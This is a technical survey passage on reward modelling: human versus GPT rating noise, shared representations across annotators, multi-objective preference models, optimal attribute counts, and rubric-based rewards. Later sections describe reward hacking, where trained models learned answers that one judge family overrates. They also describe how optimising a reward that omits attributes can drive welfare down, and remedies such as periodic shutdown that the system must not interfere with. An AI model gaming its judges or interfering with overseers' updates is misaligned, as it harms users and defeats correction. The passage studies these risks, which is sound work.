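For Gemma 2B, 20,000 human-rated responses led to a higher attribute score than 240,000 GPT-rated ones, 55.8 against 50.6. The paper cites this as a reason to be cautious about ratings from language models. For Mistral 7B, however, the GPT ratings led to the higher score, 76.3 against 66.0.

If the datasets differed only in size and label noise, the larger one would perform worse only if its noise variance were more than twelve times that of the smaller one. The Gemma result would then imply a ratio above twelve and the Mistral result a ratio below twelve. Both models used the same labels, so size and noise alone can't explain the difference.

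The datasets also contain different prompts, responses and attributes, and GPT may make consistent mistakes that averaging doesn't remove. A score of 50.6 is hardly better than guessing, so the human ratings may have led to better results because training on the GPT ratings failed for the smaller model, not because each human rating was much more accurate. The human ratings raised Gemma's score on ordinary chat from 64.2 to 84.1 but lowered it on difficult chat from 50.0 to 39.0.

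Researchers could separate the effects by having humans and GPT rate the same responses on the same attributes, then training several base models on samples of different sizes. If GPT's errors are mostly random, its disadvantage should shrink as the sample grows, but if they are mostly systematic, the error should level off.

### People in place of attributes

Most theory about shared representations in RLHF concerns people who disagree. Each person's reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, so the coefficients form a table with one column per person. The coefficients of attribute scorers form the same kind of table, with one column per attribute, and the count r(p + d) applies to both.

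Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example of why it can help to keep the columns apart. Half of the people rank three options A, C, B, and the other half rank them B, C, A. Everyone considers C almost as good as their favourite. If people always choose the option they prefer, each option wins half of its comparisons, so one reward function fitted to everybody's choices rates all three equally. Separate reward functions would reveal that C is the best compromise. (The paper's text recommends B, but its numbers favour C.)

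Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on the error for each person. In the notation used here, with d people and m comparisons from each, the squared prediction error is at most of order

r²/m + r²p log(p)/(dm)

plus a smaller term. The r²/m is the error in how one person uses the shared representation. The other term is the error in the representation itself, which falls as more people contribute. Without sharing, the error is of order p/m.

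Ignoring constants, the table gives the bound multiplied by m for 4,096 features and r = 5.

| People or attributes (d) | Shared representation | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17,060 | 4,096 |
| 1,000 | 877 | 4,096 |
| 10,000 | 110 | 4,096 |

The bound for sharing becomes the lower of the two at about 210 people. A service with thousands of users has enough people, but few projects have 210 attributes. The parameter count suggests that sharing may well help with 50 attributes too, but this theorem doesn't prove it. Zhong and colleagues' lower bound allows for a smaller error, and they link the gap to an open problem in statistics.

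The theorem also requires each person to make many more than p comparisons, so with 4,096 features it doesn't cover people who answer a few dozen questions each. However, the paper says that on the order of r² samples per person can be enough.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allows the shared representation to be non-linear. For a linear one, it compares the same two counts, r(p + d) and dp. It also considers a person who arrives after the program has learned the representation, for whom only r numbers remain to be estimated.

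A project could add an attribute in the same way. If the representation were already known accurately, a new linear scorer with r = 5 would need about 50 ratings to reach an average squared error of 0.1, compared with 40,960 from scratch. This works only if the existing representation can express the new attribute. Both papers assume that the people differ enough to provide evidence about all r combinations. Fifty attributes that all describe style would probably be little help in learning to recognise factual errors.

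Park and colleagues also analyse a method that sorts people into groups and learns one reward function per group. With more groups, each function fits its members better but has fewer labels to learn from. Designers face a similar choice when they decide whether to merge tone, tact and warmth into one attribute.

### Several dimensions from comparisons alone

A person comparing a fast but risky route with a slow but safe one may be unable to say which is better. Christiano and colleagues discarded such comparisons. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use them in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* to infer several attributes that nobody has rated. They note that the attributes have the same role here as annotators have in research on disagreement.

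In their method, a person can prefer either option, call the two equal, or call them incomparable. The designers choose the number of attributes in advance. The model gives each of the four replies a score that depends on the differences between the options on the hidden attributes:

- The score for preferring the first option is half the sum of the differences, and the score for preferring the second is minus that amount.
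- The score for "equal" is a constant α.
- The score for "incomparable" is β + γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences), which is high when the attributes point in different directions.

The probability of each reply is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two attributes, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts these replies:

| Differences | Prefers first | Prefers second | Equal | Incomparable |
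|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (−2, 2) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

The last three rows show why this model is hard to fit. When someone replies "incomparable", differences of (2, −2) and (−2, 2) both explain the reply well, but their midpoint, (0, 0), explains it badly. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either difference, so it isn't convex. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more attributes, no model that treats clear preferences, ties and conflicts in the expected way has a convex loss for all four replies. A fitting program can therefore stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest, which can't happen with the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward.

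If the program does find the best fit, the gap between predicted and true reply probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is at most of order

d^(3/2) p/√n

ignoring logarithms and the limits on the size of the coefficients and features. To keep this bound constant, a project that doubles the number of attributes needs eight times as many labels. The bound may be loose, since Drago and colleagues don't prove a matching lower one. A model with dp coefficients would normally have a KL divergence of order dp/n when labels are plentiful, and doubling d would then only double the labels needed.

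If the program stops in another valley, the bound has an extra term that more labels don't reduce. This term is proportional to how often people reply "incomparable", the reply that reveals conflicting attributes, so the guarantee is weakest when that reply is most common. For two attributes and a fixed number of features, the paper gives an efficient way to find the best fit when one exists, but it leaves the problem open for three attributes.

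Even unlimited labels and a perfect fit don't fully reveal the attributes. The model depends on the differences only through their sum and standard deviation. Differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and, up to rounding, the same standard deviation, so they lead to the same replies. With three or more attributes, infinitely many sets of scorers fit equally well. With two, the scorers are determined except for their order and the size of the conflict between them, because a strong conflict judged by a tolerant person leads to the same replies as a mild conflict judged by a sensitive one. Someone would also have to work out which attribute is speed and which is safety, since the replies don't show this.

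The sum of the attributes doesn't have this problem. Among the clear preferences, the odds of choosing the first option depend only on the sum, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. If Drago and colleagues' model is right, discarding the "incomparable" replies doesn't bias the estimate of the total reward. Those replies are needed only to separate the attributes, which can require a very varied set of questions. For p features, the paper's identification result assumes at least p(p + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, which is 55 for 10 features and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

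The method also depends on why people reply "incomparable". Drago and colleagues assume the reason is a conflict between attributes, but annotators may also give this reply because a question is unclear or they are tired. The program would then infer conflicts that don't exist.

The model is suited only to two or three attributes. With more, γ has to be so large that two options can seem incomparable even when one is clearly better. For ten attributes, γ must exceed about 2.1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the model then gives "incomparable" a probability of at least 98% even if one option is better by 3 on one attribute and equal on the other nine. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible replies can identify only a limited number of attributes under any model.

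## How many components a learned objective should have

To find how many attributes a reward should have, we compare the error from leaving an attribute out with the error from estimating its weight. We again treat the scorers as exact, so only the weights are uncertain. The figures below are our own calculations unless we name a source.

### Omission error and estimation error

Suppose the attributes are uncorrelated and vary equally between options, and the designers can rank them by importance. The true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Leaving out the k-th attribute means giving it a weight of zero, which is an error of 1/k and adds 1/k² to the prediction error. Estimating the first k weights with separate questions adds k²/n when σ = 1, so

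total error = 1/(k+1)² + 1/(k+2)² + … + k²/n ≈ 1/k + k²/n

The slope of the right-hand side is −1/k² + 2k/n, which is zero when

k = (n/2)^(1/3)

With 1,000 labels, the best number of attributes is about 8. The eighth attribute removes 0.0156 of omission error and adds 0.015 of estimation error, so it is barely worth including. The ninth removes 0.0123 and adds 0.017, so including it increases the total error. About half of that 0.017 is the error in the new weight, and the rest comes from having fewer labels for each of the other eight weights.

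If every question provides information about all k weights, the estimation error is only k/n. The total is then about 1/k + k/n, which is smallest when k = √n, or about 32 for 1,000 labels.

| Labels (n) | Best k, separate questions | Total error | Best k, joint questions | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.18 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 0.086 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 0.040 | 316 | 0.006 |

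Joint questions do better with 1,000 labels than separate questions do with 10,000. They also make a much longer list worthwhile.

The best number of attributes depends heavily on how fast the weights fall from one attribute to the next. If each weight is half the one before, the best list has only four attributes when using separate questions and 1,000 labels. If 50 attributes all have weights near 1, as in the running example, including the fiftieth removes an error of 1 and adds an error of 0.099. Keeping only eight of those 50 would raise the total error from 2.5 to more than 40.

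Leaving an attribute out of the objective adds less error if it is correlated with one that stays in. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and a weight of 1 each, leaving one out adds an error of 0.36 instead of 1, because the other can take a weight of 1.8. This works only while the correlation lasts, and a system that maximises the reward may find options with a lot of the rewarded attribute and none of the missing one.

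### When omission has no upper limit

In the calculation so far, each omission does a fixed amount of harm, which is reasonable when a system chooses among options like those in the data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a system that keeps changing the world to increase its reward. Their world has L attributes, and human welfare rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits the attributes jointly, and each attribute has a minimum value. The system's reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The system moves through feasible states until the reward approaches its maximum.

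If the system settles in some state, every omitted attribute has reached its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little further to raise a rewarded one. Reaching these minimums may be harmless if they are high enough.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which it isn't harmless. For every welfare level u, the feasible states with welfare of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any reward that omits an attribute, and any level u, welfare ends up below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof has three steps:

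1. Take all feasible states with welfare of at least u. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states gives the highest reward in the set.
2. Starting from that state, lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one. The reward rises, and the new state is feasible if the floor is low enough.
3. The highest possible reward is therefore greater than any reward in the set. A system that gets close enough to it must have left the set, so welfare is below u.

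Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some u, the system can maximise some reward that omits an attribute while welfare keeps returning to at least u.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the welfare gained per unit of resource used on it. Their condition holds if welfare and resource use are both sums over attributes, every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and the resources needed per unit of each attribute never drop below some positive amount. Without diminishing returns, a system that leaves an attribute out of its reward can still do no harm, for example when that attribute and a rewarded one are interchangeable one for one, both in what people want and in what the resources allow.

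The planner with logarithmic welfare also meets the theorem's condition. Suppose two attributes matter equally and the planner's reward omits the second. With a guaranteed minimum share of 10%, the omission lowers welfare by 1.0 compared with an equal split. The loss is 3.2 with a minimum of 1%, 7.8 with a minimum of 0.01%, and infinite with no minimum.

The loss is much smaller in the paper's own content recommendation example. The paper presents this example as meeting the conditions, but the constraint is a sum of squares, so pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Maximising only ad revenue and engagement therefore sets each to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, which gives a utility of 14.1 instead of 20.

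Given this result, zero is a dangerous default weight for a system that can reallocate resources freely. The rule of eight attributes would leave every later attribute unprotected, however small its weight. The danger is smaller for a system that picks one of a few drafts, since there may be no draft in which any attribute is near its floor. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about optimisation pressure. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its reward is specified with an astronomical number of bits. But any number of bits is enough to specify a reward that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

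### Remedies for missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies. The first forbids the system from changing any attribute that the reward omits. If the reward matches human welfare when those attributes stay at their current values, every increase in reward is an equal increase in welfare. But the system then has to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has described to it.

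Another remedy is to let people update the reward or switch the system off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two updates the system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. In the worst case, the best response is to switch it off at once. But if the system is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it spends on rewarded ones, a reward that contains the most sensitive attributes increases welfare, at least for small changes.

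Suppose a planner with logarithmic welfare has three equally important attributes with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and sensitivities of 1.7, 3.3 and 10. A reward based only on the third attribute is safe at first, because any resource moved to that attribute does more good there. This is no longer guaranteed once the third attribute's share catches up with the second's.

Combining the two ideas removes that limit. At each update, the reward contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. In the example, it first trades the 60% share against the 10% share until both are 35%. The next update includes the second attribute, which now has the smallest share, and the process converges to equal shares. It can stop only when all sensitivities are equal, which is the best state because welfare has diminishing returns.

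A reward that uses two attributes at a time can thus reach the optimum, but it saves fewer labels than it seems to. People have to know which attributes are most and least sensitive in the current state, which requires some information about all L of them. The paper assumes they know this and doesn't count the judgements needed to find out. Ranking sensitivities is easier than measuring them, but the ranking changes as the system acts, so the project has to spread its labels over many updates. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not interfere with their updates.

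### Weights with the wrong sign

Including an attribute is also risky, because its estimated weight may have the wrong sign. Suppose every true weight in the running example is 0.3 instead of 1, and the noise is normally distributed.

| Attributes (d) | Typical error of one weight | Chance of a wrong sign | Expected number of wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.001% | near 0 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 1.7% | 0.3 |
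| 50 | 0.22 | 9.0% | 4.5 |

If each of the 1,000 labels informed all 50 weights, the typical error would be 0.03 and wrong signs would practically never occur.

A system with no weight on an attribute is indifferent to it, whereas a system with a negative weight sacrifices other attributes to reduce it. In the content recommendation example, with its four equally important attributes, a system whose reward omits community well-being sets the other three to 5.8 each, and utility is 17.3. If the weight on well-being has the right size but the wrong sign, the system sets well-being to −5 and the others to 5, and utility falls to 10. Reversing the sign of a weight w gives a squared error of (2w)² = 4w², four times the w² from omitting it.

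Most wrong signs in the running example are less extreme. With 50 attributes, the negative estimates average −0.10, with an average squared error of 0.17. Omitting those attributes would reduce that error to 0.09. Estimating all 50 weights is still better than omitting them all, because the average squared error across all 50 is only 0.05. For the planner with logarithmic welfare, a negative weight is no worse than a zero weight, since both push the attribute to its minimum share.

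Designers often know the sign of a weight before they collect any labels. If they are sure that accuracy is good, they can replace a negative estimate of its weight with a small positive one. Even replacing the negative estimates with zero would lower the summed squared error for 50 attributes from 2.5 to about 2.1.

A component can be worth including even if the designers are only fairly sure of its weight's sign. Suppose they know the weight's size, w, but have a probability p of getting its sign wrong. Using the full size has an expected loss of 4pw², which is less than the loss of w² from omitting the component if p is below 25%. Multiplying the weight by 1 − 2p lowers the expected loss to 4p(1 − p)w². With a 10% chance of a wrong sign, the best default is 80% of the full size, and its expected loss is 36% of the loss from omission.

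### Many attributes with few free weights

A reward can have many more attributes than weights estimated from labels, because designers can set default weights for the other attributes, either from general knowledge or by giving a group of attributes a common value. The trade-off then applies only to the estimated weights.

Suppose the true weights are again 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the designers' guesses are typically off by 50%. Using the guess for the k-th weight adds 1/(4k²) to the error, a quarter of what omitting that component would add. With separate questions and 1,000 labels, estimating five weights and guessing the rest gives the lowest total error, 0.070. If the designers instead omit every component they don't estimate, the lowest error they can reach with 1,000 labels is 0.18, and they would need nearly 20,000 labels to reach 0.070.

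The proposal also works in the running example, where 50 weights have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. Estimating 20 of them and setting the other 30 to 1 gives a total error of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for estimating all 50 and 2.0 for estimating none. Shrinkage gives an error of 1.1, which is lower than any such split can achieve, so a project that can use it doesn't need to divide the weights sharply into free and default ones.

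A reward that gives positive weight to every attribute people care about can still lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers rewards that rise with every such attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates, such as a + 2b when people want 2a + b. It proves that some reward of this kind can lead to a catastrophe if the feasible states include a terrible one that no other state beats on every attribute.

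The harm again depends on whether returns diminish. For the planner with logarithmic welfare, swapping the weights from 2a + b to a + 2b changes the shares from 2:1 to 1:2 and lowers welfare by 0.69. Omitting either attribute could lower welfare without limit. With a linear reward over the same budget, swapping the weights and omitting an attribute can have the same result, because the planner gives everything to b whether the reward is a + 2b or b alone.

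Every attribute in the reward also needs a scorer. If the scorer's errors are random and the weight is correct, including the attribute is better than omitting it as long as the variance of those errors is smaller than the attribute's variance between options. This condition is easy to meet on ordinary data, but it can fail under heavy optimisation, which favours options whose scores are too high.

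### Evidence from rubrics

Rubrics are the main place where developers now use long lists of attributes. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested how accuracy changes with the amount of material in a rubric. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, looked at labelled pairs of images and wrote candidate rubrics to explain why people preferred one image of each pair. A second step merged the candidates into one rubric, and the model used it to judge new pairs. As *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports, agreement with human choices rose with the number of candidates per labelled pair:

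| Candidates per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

These figures don't show that a reward with 20 criteria beats a reward with one, because a single candidate can contain several criteria and the merging step determines how many remain. The experiment also involved no numerical weights, since the judge read the whole rubric and gave one verdict. The results do support giving a judge more material when doing so adds no weights. The paper still uses five candidates by default to save computation, and warns that a larger number is more likely to include noisy or redundant criteria.

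Other work compresses the criteria. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write criteria for ten preference pairs at a time and kept the most varied set they could. They measured variety with the coding rate, which is larger when the criteria's numerical representations point in more varied directions. The gain from adding criteria turned negative at about 60, and the process stopped after 70 pairs. They then grouped the criteria under five headings, but each heading still contains concrete checks, so the final rubric doesn't reduce the reward to five attributes.

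The stopping point is weak evidence that people have only about 60 criteria. With the paper's settings and representations of length 1, even 60 criteria with nothing in common would have reached 97% of the highest possible coding rate. The coding rate would therefore level off at about 60 criteria however many distinct things people cared about, although a negative gain does indicate that criteria overlap.

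With a 32B judge, the varied set of criteria scored 82.3% on the RewardBench2 benchmark, compared with 79.1% for a random selection. Grouping the criteria added 1.1 points over a flat list. An 8B judge with a rubric from the 70 pairs scored 80.9%, while a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. But the 8B judge already scored 74.4% without any rubric, so most of its ability to predict what people prefer came from its earlier training. Without that training, 70 labels would not be enough to estimate 60 weights.

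Removing criteria also provides evidence of redundancy. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) randomly removed a few criteria from each training example and retrained the reward model. Most examples had at least seven criteria to begin with. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. This is consistent with only a few attributes being important, but the model still received both responses and could have learned the missing criteria from the preference labels.

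In a short list, the choice of criteria matters too. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search for answers to questions, and scored each step by the plain average of three criteria written for that step. On one benchmark, a 4B model trained this way answered 42.8% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% when every step was scored on the same three criteria. Neither version has weights to estimate, so the difference comes from what the criteria cover.

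*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives another argument for long lists, which is that a judge's independent errors average out over equally weighted criteria, just as label noise averages out over labels. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. If one of 20 criteria has half the total weight, the noise is as large as with about four equally weighted criteria. But adding criteria makes the average more informative only if they partly measure the same thing. If they vary independently, the differences between responses shrink as fast as the noise.

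### What rubrics leave out

Training against rubrics provides some evidence about what happens when an objective leaves things out. In the rubric collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines, 90.2% of the weight rewards a response for containing something and 8.6% rewards it for avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Models trained on these rubrics satisfied more criteria, but their responses became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The paper notes that this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

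*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger conflict. Under one judge model, training on a rubric raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered scores on a separate set of physician criteria by 28.1 points. Under a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss only 8.2.

Missing attributes may not explain all of that loss. The share of physician criteria that the related judge marked as satisfied but the other marked as unmet rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. So the model had partly learned to produce answers that one family of judges overrates. Adding criteria for the missing attributes would not fix that, because the same judge would score them.

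A long list of criteria doesn't necessarily require a separate weight for each one. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) train a network that reads a criterion's text and predicts how hard it is to satisfy and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. The number of parameters therefore doesn't grow with the number of criteria. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO, a standard training method.

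In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further and train a model to write both the criteria and their weights for each new question. They collected more than 5,000 pairs of research reports, and at least three experts compared each pair. One comparison per question can't determine all of that question's weights, but the model learns from all the comparisons together. Each comparison tests only whether the weighted total ranks the preferred report first, so an individual weight can still be badly wrong.

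### Choosing the weights at the time of use

A project can also keep the attribute scores separate and let each user choose the weights later. Suppose three actions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) on two attributes. A user who cares about only one attribute wants the first or second action, and a user who weights both equally wants the third. A system that has learned only the best action for each attribute would never offer the third.

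Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, calculates how much experience a system needs to serve every possible set of weights. The system knows m reward functions but not how its actions change the situation, which it learns by querying a simulator. It must then find a policy within ε of the best for any weighted average of the rewards, without further queries. In the worst case, the number of queries is of order

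(S A H³/ε²) × min(S, 1 + log m)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the effective length of the task. The formula ignores logarithms of quantities other than m. Going from 5 objectives to 50 raises the last factor from 2.6 to 4.9, if there are at least five states. The cost stops growing with m when the factor reaches S.

The growth is so slow because similar weights lead to similar rewards. The user's reward can be approximated by drawing some of the m rewards at random, with probabilities equal to the user's weights, and averaging them. If there are 1,000 combinations of state and action, some average of 415 draws is within 0.1 of the user's reward for every combination, however large m is. The system therefore only has to plan for a finite set of averages, and the logarithm of the size of that set grows with log m. Wang's proof combines coarse and fine approximations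 of this kind to avoid losing accuracy.

The bound counts simulator queries, not human labels. It assumes known attribute scores and exact user weights, both of which human feedback has to supply. Leaving the weights unspecified takes little simulated experience, but someone still has to determine them, and a single user will answer far fewer questions than a project's annotators.

Shrinkage helps here as well. Suppose users' true weights vary around the average with a variance of 0.25, and each user states each weight once, with noise of standard deviation 1. Using the stated weights unchanged gives an expected squared error of 1 per weight, compared with 0.25 for giving every user the average weights. Shrinking each stated weight four-fifths of the way towards the average lowers the error to 0.20.
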